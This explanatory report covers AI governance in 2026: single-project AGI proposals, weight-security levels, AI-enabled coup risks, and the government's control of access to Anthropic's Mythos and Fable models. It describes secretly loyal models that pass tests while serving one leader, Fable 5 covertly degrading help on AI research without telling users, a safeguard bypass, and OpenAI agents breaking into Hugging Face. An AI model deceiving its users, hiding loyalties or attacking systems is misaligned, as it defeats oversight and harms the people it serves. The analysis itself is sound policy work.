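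*Astral Codex Ten* cites the lag between closed and open models as a reason not to campaign against open weights now. It argues that if developers learn to control their closed models, they will have about six months to prepare for an uncontrolled open one. It predicts that criminal misuse will start small and that governments will react strongly once it starts, so it recommends saving political effort for preventing AI takeover, which might come without a warning. It says that most AI safety organisations have also stayed quietly neutral, so Amodei's critics are wrong if they take the whole safety camp to be lobbying for a ban.

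His plan has a weakness that he partly admits. AI may improve so fast that no small attack comes before a very large one. Also, a government that reacts to the first attack cannot recall the model that made it possible. It could only prevent the release of stronger ones.

The lag also limits what one country can achieve alone. If the United States forbade its developers to publish capable models, the ban would delay an attacker only until a developer elsewhere published an equally good one. In 2026 the leading open models were Chinese, so for most purposes the delay would be zero. It would be perhaps four to seven months if an American company had been about to publish a frontier model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already choose to keep their best models closed.

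Gomes argues that a ban would also change where people get their models, because users who lose an approved source turn to unsupervised ones. He cites a smuggling network that obtained at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before the American authorities broke it up. That case concerns hardware, but model weights are far easier to smuggle because they are digital files.

Controls on chips and distillation might lengthen the lag without restricting what anyone publishes. Amodei believes that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. That model was behind the frontier, so it does not contradict Amodei's view, but it does suggest that chip controls will not stop capable open models from appearing. Amodei accepts that compulsory testing would be effective only if it were global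 and included China. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because the Chinese government has as much to fear from an epidemic as anyone else.

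## Proposals for a single secured project

The compulsory tests that Amodei wants would still leave several companies building frontier models. Some researchers and officials want a single national or international project to build the most capable systems instead. They mostly write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as people at nearly every mental task, or superintelligence, which would be far better. Some of the most detailed objections to a single project come from AI safety researchers.

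### Three plans

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that states create one institution by treaty and forbid everyone else to train advanced models. They suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the later American laws. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs, and would keep specialised chips from countries that stayed out. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and build stronger ones only if it succeeded.

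Its researchers would work in an isolated facility, perhaps in Singapore, on computers cut off from the internet. They would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not do similar work after leaving. All member states would share the benefits, such as new medicines, but few would see the most advanced research. The proposal doesn't specify a governing board or voting rule, so a small country could not tell before joining whether it would have any say. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that restates the plan, proposes "democratic oversight" in which world leaders and AI experts would decide what is safe to build, though most people's role in that oversight would be very indirect.

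Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects an American project instead. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would take charge of AGI in some form by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Aschenbrenner wants less secrecy than the Manhattan Project had, which built the first atomic bombs without even the vice president knowing, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could sell civilian applications.

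He calls this mainly a forecast, but he also defends it, arguing that a start-up cannot keep Chinese spies out and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful military weapon. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such forecasts help bring about the dangerous world they describe by encouraging governments to treat AGI as a matter of national defence.

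The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* gave the idea some official support. The commission advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, and all 12 members approved the report. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX Rating", which gives an order top priority.

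| | MAGIC | Aschenbrenner's project | The commission's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Member states | A joint venture of companies and the US government | Not stated |
| Staff | Vetted experts from many countries | A few hundred researchers from the merged companies | Not stated, but contractors would do much of the work |
| Overseer | Member states, by unstated rules | A government chain of command, with a role for Congress | Not stated |
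| Could others build AGI? | No | Not in the West, and other countries would agree not to | Yes |
| First aim | Safety | Staying ahead of authoritarian states | Reaching AGI first |

The commission's recommendation would let several companies share the money and keep competing, although the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a single secret laboratory. The recommendation also does not mention the risk of losing control of AGI. A programme devoted to racing could increase the danger that MAGIC is supposed to prevent.

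### What "secure" requires

Hausenloy et al. and Aschenbrenner each expect the project they propose to protect its weights better than private companies do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), sets out what good protection would take. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it would probably stop.

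| Level | What it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Untargeted or moderate attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The same states, when they want one target above all others |

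Each level adds measures to those of the level below. At SL2, a developer keeps the weights only on servers in guarded data centres. At SL3, employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the developer runs a programme to detect disloyal staff. At SL4, the developer also audits the code inside all the hardware it uses, isolates the stored weights, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a strict limit could make copying them slow enough for guards to notice.

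A small company could reach SL2 with commercial products and good habits. The higher levels favour large organisations because much of the cost, such as expert teams that attack the system to test it, is about the same however little the company earns. They also favour states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the strongest attackers as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, and RAND's interviewees said that the public never hears of most such attacks. An intelligence agency knows some of the techniques involved because it uses them. A government can also investigate spies and defend a building against an armed attack.

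High security also conflicts with serving customers. RAND assumes that a commercial developer must keep its model available online, which limits how far it can isolate the weights. A state project that sold nothing could disconnect its computers from the internet, but then the public could not use the model.

None of this requires state ownership or a single project. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later paper by the RAND study's first author, Sella Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level. A government could give the same help to three or four companies. State control does not guarantee security either, since RAND's examples of serious breaches include ones at several American intelligence agencies.

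Knowledge is harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) found 44 ways to steal the methods that improve AI systems, and noted that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these methods. A secured project therefore has to control what its researchers say as well as what they copy. MAGIC's conditions of employment are so harsh for this reason, and they would also stop a researcher from telling a journalist that the project was doing something wrong.

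It is hard to know how secure the leading developers were in 2026. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that developers do not publicly state their security levels. She said that model weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A developer that allows weights to be stored this way does not meet SL2. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up a national project, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. If so, probably none had reached the top two levels in 2025. Most companies in that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index described their protections adequately, but a description does not show which attackers the protections would stop.

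The five levels cover only theft of a model's weights. They do not cover control over the model, which OpenAI lacked when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### How a small group could seize power

Security against theft does not prevent misuse by the people who run a project. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, examines this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar analyse how a few people, or even one, could take over a state using AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup, and they include established democracies among the states at risk.

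*AI-enabled coups* points out that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and that these people can refuse. AI could remove that check if a head of state or general replaced them with systems loyal only to him.

A second danger is secret loyalty. The head of an AI project could train a model to appear to obey its lawful users while serving him. Military robots built on such a model might pass every security test and still take his side in a crisis. Because other companies and ministries might adopt the same model, one person could gain hidden influence over many institutions.

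The third danger is exclusive access. A few senior people in a project or government might have sole use of an AI better than any human at planning, persuasion and hacking. Even if the AI had no hidden instructions, they could use it to build up their power until nobody could stop them.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three forms of takeover. Plotters could turn an existing army against the state, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his office. The last would be hardest to recognise in time, because each step might look like ordinary politics.

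Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, watch frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A single project could adopt most of these safeguards, but it would rule out having several independent suppliers. An army that bought all its AI from one project would have no second system to check the first. Audits would also be harder. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competing projects employ people with both the skill to expose malpractice and a reason to do so. After a merger, these people would all work for the same employer.

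Aschenbrenner also fears a coup, but by a company. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. He therefore wants to rely on the checks that have restrained the American state for centuries, including courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders. He adds that nobody gives companies nuclear weapons as a check on the government's.

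His argument about employees undermines this answer. If AI can replace a company's staff, it can also replace many of the officers and soldiers whose refusal he relies on. Nuclear weapons have always needed people to guard and launch them. His comparison does show that a state can control a dangerous weapon lawfully for a long time, but only under conditions that advanced AI might end.

### Where ethics researchers would agree

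Much of this reasoning resembles the ethics researchers' case against concentrated power. Davidson and colleagues, like Gebru, refuse to rely on the good intentions of whoever controls AI and want outsiders to be able to discover abuse. Forethought also argues that a single project would unfairly leave most people with less influence and less access to advanced AI. This is close to the ethics researchers' premise that people affected by a technology should have a say in it.

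Forethought and Gebru disagree about how capable AI must become before the danger is real. The kind of coup Forethought describes requires systems far more capable than Gebru expects anyone to build. The ethics argument applies to any system that companies or officials use to make decisions about people. It also applies to lawful power that nobody can hold to account. A consortium that followed its treaty and never attempted a coup could still refuse to reveal whose writing it had trained on or how it treated its data workers.

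The two camps therefore want different remedies. Auditing a model for secret loyalties and sharing it with selected parties are mostly forms of privileged access, and could stop a plot without telling the public anything. In its analysis of a single project, Forethought does suggest broad transparency about the project's capabilities and risks. Ethics researchers would welcome this, but it would cover AGI rather than labour or data. Gebru warns that treating AI as a national security matter removes decisions from public debate, a warning that applies directly to Aschenbrenner's plan. A secret project controlled by intelligence agencies might satisfy him on security but give her more to object to than OpenAI does.

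### One project or several

Forethought concluded in 2024 that merging Western AGI development into one project would "probably" do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stressed that it was very unsure. The balance of harm and benefit depends on how merging would affect theft and racing, and on what would happen if somebody captured the project.

Fewer projects give thieves fewer targets. Suppose, for illustration, that each project has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. With four projects and independent thefts, the chance of at least one theft is about 34 per cent, so a merger would reduce it by more than two-thirds. But a single national project would be a more attractive target, and Forethought expects other states to try harder, and perhaps earlier, to steal its weights. If the extra effort made a theft 3.4 times as likely, the advantage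 would disappear. The advantage would also shrink if all four projects shared a weakness, because one method would then work against all of them. A merger would not reduce exposure that depends on total size, such as the number of employees a spy could bribe.

A merger should also reduce racing, since Western developers would no longer have Western rivals to beat. With less pressure, they could spend more time on safety, and there would be fewer attempts at AGI in which something could go wrong. But competition can also help safety, because rivals sometimes compete to look responsible and examine one another's products. Regulation might also slow several projects without a merger, and in 2026 some company leaders called for a coordinated slowdown.

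The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling American chips might speed up the American project, and a larger lead would give it time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. Even with a large lead, pausing would be politically difficult if Congress had created the project to beat China. The commission's proposal would have this problem from the start. MAGIC would avoid it if China joined, but Hausenloy and colleagues chose not to examine whether such a treaty is politically possible.

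Several projects look better than one when the danger is capture by a faction, although they give plotters more opportunities. Suppose a faction has a 5 per cent chance of taking control of any one project. With four projects, the chance that at least one is captured is about 19 per cent. However, the other three would have comparable AI with which to detect and resist the faction, whereas nobody could match a captured single project. If we assume that nothing would stop a faction that controlled the single project, four projects are safer as long as the other three would prevent a takeover at least 73 per cent of the time.

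The ability of rival projects to restrain one another depends mostly on how close together they are. If AI soon does most AI research, the leader might pull so far ahead that its rivals could no longer restrain it. Power would then concentrate even without a merger, and a publicly supervised project might be safer than a private company that happened to win. If the leading projects stay within a few months of one another, each can still restrain the others.

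Much also depends on whether rules would still bind a single project once it became very powerful. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and forbidding the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. It doubts that these limits would last, because the project could survive without respecting them. A company with rivals, by contrast, loses customers if it keeps its best model to itself, whatever the law requires.

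The case for a single project is therefore strongest if loss of control is likely, racing is its main cause, and China would join. A purely American project is harder to justify because it would weaken domestic checks and might intensify the race with China. If governments can protect several developers well, there is even less reason to merge them. Hausenloy and colleagues also considered an intermediate arrangement, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but warned that it would be harder to secure and control.

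Forethought returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The International AGI Project Series*, a set of unfinished papers on governments building AGI together. One of them, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. In a Forethought podcast about the series, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the work on coups, discussed an American-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon. Unlike MAGIC, this work covers who could join and how members would vote. But if China stayed outside an American-led coalition, the race would continue. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the research.

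### Public ownership in 2026

Politicians in 2026 talked more about owning AI companies than about merging them. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. According to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, the companies would have to hand over the shares, and the government would get votes and equal representation on each board. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reported that American officials had already talked to companies, including OpenAI, about giving up shares voluntarily. President Trump called the idea "almost" a partnership with the public.

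Supporters of state control have different reasons for it. Sanders wants the public to share the profits and influence what the companies do. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. He is concerned about the power of the rich, but his argument is close to Aschenbrenner's. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman said in March that a government project might be a better way to build AGI, though he thought such a project unlikely. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes all such proposals and places them in a long line of demands for political control of new technologies.

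*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun through subsidies, government contracts and small shareholdings. Kalash favours limited public stakes, and the mildest version he describes would carry no votes. A non-voting stake would share some of the profits without changing who makes decisions, so it would neither secure the weights nor end a race. It would also give the state a financial reason to regulate the companies leniently. By June 2026 the American government's $10 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel was worth about $50 billion, and Trump said he "should have asked for more".

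Sanders's version would change much more, because one government would hold half the votes in every company. The companies would keep their separate staff, models and weights, so a thief would have as many targets as before. The government could use its votes to slow a race or to demand disclosure of training data and working conditions, a disclosure ethics researchers have long sought. A president who wanted to misuse AI could use the same votes to appoint loyal directors at every company, and the companies might then stop checking one another.

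## Claude Mythos and Fable: access for approved organisations

For 18 days in June 2026, government officials decided who could use Anthropic's two newest models, although Congress had not given the government a vote in any AI company. Access to the models' predecessor had also been gated since April, with Anthropic itself choosing the users.

Anthropic announced the predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of those flaws. Criminals could use the model to break into computers, while software companies could use it to find and repair the flaws first. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, but not to the public.

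| Date (2026) | Change in access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations can join | Anthropic, after working with the government |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Foreign nationals lose both new models, and Anthropic then withdraws them from everyone | Commerce Department |
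| 26 June | Selected American organisations, reportedly about 100, regain Mythos 5 | Commerce Department |
| 30 June | The controls end, and Fable 5 returns the next day | Commerce Department |

### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides the company itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

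The White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access, but on 2 June the company announced about 150 more partners, after what it described as several weeks of close work with the government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not mention the request, so readers cannot tell from it whether officials had changed their minds or had negotiated a smaller number.

The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic picked organisations where a successful attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

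These criteria suit a programme with few places, because repairing one widely used product protects everyone who relies on it. But Anthropic published them as a description of the organisations it had chosen, so an applicant could not hold the company to them. In its announcements, Anthropic describes most partners only by type, sets no deadline for decisions, and offers those it refuses neither reasons nor an appeal. In June it said it was planning a programme to which cybersecurity organisations could apply "in a more systematic manner", which suggests that the first rounds were fairly informal.

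Some launch partners also had business ties with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold its models through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google had also invested in the company. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since any list of companies whose software the world depends on would include all three. But nobody outside Anthropic could check how it would treat a competitor or critic that asked to join.

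### How dangerous Mythos was

Anthropic had commercial reasons to describe its model as extraordinarily powerful, so tests by others carry more weight. The best come from the British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level security exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

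The institute also built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over, a task that required 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the task in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second network, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

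The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network. This finding is serious because many hospitals and town councils have systems like that, but it does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded bank.

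Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes writing exploits from finding flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen sets of test results, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of that trend. Epoch did the analysis independently but took many of the scores from AI companies' own reports.

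Epoch found less evidence of a leap in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. A better model could explain the increase, but Glasswing also gave companies a lot of money to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in that code and raised four false alarms. Epoch still concluded that the danger was more than hype, because wide access to such models would force everyone to repair software much faster.

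Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month and a half. This is the most quoted figure but the least independent. Some partners published details, such as Mozilla's 271 repairs to one version of Firefox. Most could not do so without exposing users to attack before the repairs reached them, so outsiders have to trust the total.

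Anthropic published better evidence about a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked a sample of the flaws the model had rated serious.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
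| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. If the same rate applied to the rest of the sample, the search would have found almost 3,900 serious flaws, which is fewer than the model's own count but still a very large number for one model to find in a few months.

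Anthropic also worried about biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for the June models describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three were experts in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three expert pairs, and outside graders estimated that such plans would normally take about 72 working days. Six pairs are too few to prove much, but Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded team trying to develop a new biological weapon. It judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for the worst danger, but admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

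According to the system card, Anthropic thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority. This bears on the case for secure labs, because choosing customers carefully keeps a model away from ordinary criminals but, by Anthropic's assessment, protects much less against the strongest attackers.

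### Fable 5 and the limits that users could not see

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model with identical weights, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests and sent risky ones in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this rerouting happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

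A week earlier, the company had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for a general release. Its launch announcement said its safeguards were now robust enough. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and American and British officials had helped to test the result, so the progress may have been real. But the public had to take the company's word that the risk had become acceptable within seven days. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so it could investigate attacks, which made the wider access less private.

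Fable 5 also had a restriction that concerned Anthropic's rivals. On the day of release, the 319-page system card said that the model would give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would deliberately weaken these answers without notifying the user, whereas users whose biology questions went to Opus 4.8 saw a notice.

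*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. Anthropic planned to alter the user's request or adjust the model, and estimated this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Anthropic therefore made the policy public from the first day, though deep inside a long document, but kept its effect on any particular person secret.

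Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. It also noted that its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. OpenAI had similarly cited both safety and competition when it withheld details of GPT-4 in 2023. In both cases, outsiders had difficulty separating the two motives.

People who usually disagree with each other criticised the policy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes open-model researchers, a former Anthropic employee and people in the safety field. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of fast.ai complained that Anthropic was still using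 its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried the same.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made a narrower complaint in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He thought Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, even if the filters annoyed people. He objected to making a model less capable without telling the user, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research as well.

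Anthropic did roughly that within a day or two. It told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The 11 June version of the system card describes the new arrangement. Requests about frontier AI development now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and software developers who connect directly to Fable 5 receive a reason when it refuses.

The restriction itself remained. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also defended it on national security grounds, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic said the limits did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Now that refusals are visible, researchers can at least test that claim by counting how often the system blocks harmless work. While the limits were hidden, someone comparing AI models could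 not have known whether a poor answer from Fable 5 was due to a lack of ability or a deliberate limit.

Howard proposed the reverse policy, in which the company with the best model would stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else do so. He argued that this would spread power without advancing the frontier. Once another developer caught up, however, it would have to accept the same rule or the race would resume. But Howard did identify the weak point in Anthropic's case, which is that if faster AI development is dangerous in itself, it is still dangerous when Anthropic does it. Anthropic must also argue that it is more careful than its competitors, and they have no reason to accept its judgement on that.

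### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic lost control over its own models before the week ended. At 5:21 on the Friday afternoon, it received a letter from the US government ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

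Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report had reached the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model had identified some software flaws and shown how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same material to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including a small, cheap one of its own, could also show how to exploit that one.

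If those tests are right, the marginal risk was close to zero, because an attacker could have done the same thing with a model already on the market. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product, but the government never published evidence against the company's account. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Officials may have known something they could not reveal, or they may equally have been alarmed by a result that sounded worse than it was.

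The order's legal basis was also secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues it was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often done this by letter to companies that sell chips to China, but had never used the power to keep a widely available AI model from every foreigner.

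Those affected had little chance to challenge such an order. The act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim. Customers had even less recourse because the letter was not addressed to them. A hospital that had just started using Mythos 5 to check its software could appeal only to Anthropic, which could not help.

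Just Security also notes the suspicion that officials were singling Anthropic out. The company had refused to let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department had then labelled it a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic was contesting that label when the June order arrived. No published evidence connects the two disputes. Publishing the order with reasons would have made the suspicion easier to test, and applying the same rule to rival models with the same abilities would have removed much of it.

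On 26 June the Commerce Department let a selected group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government published no selection criteria, and Anthropic neither named the organisations nor said how many there were. The German broadcaster DW described them as a small group of cybersecurity firms, while *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) refers to government-approved organisations and trusted partners. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had named its launch partners and explained what the other organisations with access had in common.

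The department lifted the controls four days later, and Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the decision. Lutnick wrote in a letter, which Baran quotes, that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to make the models available abroad or to foreigners in the United States. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work with it on how to release current and future models. The department reserved the right to bring back the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

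Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. If the original finding posed as little danger as Anthropic claims, the classifier mainly reassured the government while inconveniencing ordinary users.

### Early access for the government

The June order came ten days after the White House chose a more cooperative approach. On 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded, the president issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on early government access to frontier models. It also set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software flaws. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks while officials developed this approach.

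After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded access to important new models and their safeguards before release, and to assign technical staff to help test them. It also promised a large amount of computing power for government research and quick warnings when somebody defeats a safeguard. Anthropic hopes to develop an industry standard from this work, which it describes as voluntary. However, the Commerce Department had cited Anthropic's promises to cooperate as its reason for lifting the controls and had kept the power to reimpose them, so Anthropic could not easily stop cooperating.

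Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of broken safeguards. Few developers could make the same bargain. A start-up with a strong model but no spare staff or computing power would have much less to offer if officials suspended its product. The leading companies may therefore find this kind of informal regulation easier to survive than a published rule with fixed duties, even though Anthropic was the first to suffer from it.

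Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common scale for judging how serious a method of defeating safeguards is. The draft criteria are how much the method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could learn it. The first resembles the marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues, and by that standard the finding that led to the June order would probably have scored low. The scale would be an improvement on a secret letter, but large companies are drafting it to judge their own products, and officials could come to rely on it before anyone else has had much say in it.

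### Organisations and people left outside

Small firms could almost never meet Glasswing's main criterion, because an attack on their code rarely affects 100 million people. They still benefited when a large supplier repaired a product they used. From 9 June they could buy Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, though it would not help with most security work. Anthropic offered them Claude Security, which uses Anthropic's public models to search code, and let some verified professionals use those models with fewer safeguards.

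Anthropic admitted that this was not enough, estimating that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, Glasswing's roughly 200 partners would be 0.2 per cent of the total. The exclusion did practical harm in July, when Fable 5's safeguards hindered Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents.

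Most open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, received reports of flaws from the programme but not access to the model that had found them. Several told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down because it was reporting flaws faster than they could fix them. They were already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-generated bug reports from other people. Anthropic donated $4 million, 4% of what it set aside for credits to use its own model, which seems a poor balance when the company says that repair has become the bottleneck.

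Foreign governments and companies depended on decisions in Washington. The expansion of 2 June had included partners from more than 15 countries, but ten days later no foreign national could use the new models, and on 26 June only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. At the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating with the American government over access for its international partners. The British government was in a better position than most, since its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5's safeguards before release, but other countries could not count on testing models early. Gomes's argument that governments need models nobody can withdraw looks stronger after these weeks.

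The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If these checks became normal, an engineer from India working legally in California might have to prove her citizenship to use the same software as her colleagues, or lose access to it. Ethics researchers have long objected to systems that sort people this way, and companies would be building such a system because of a safety measure.

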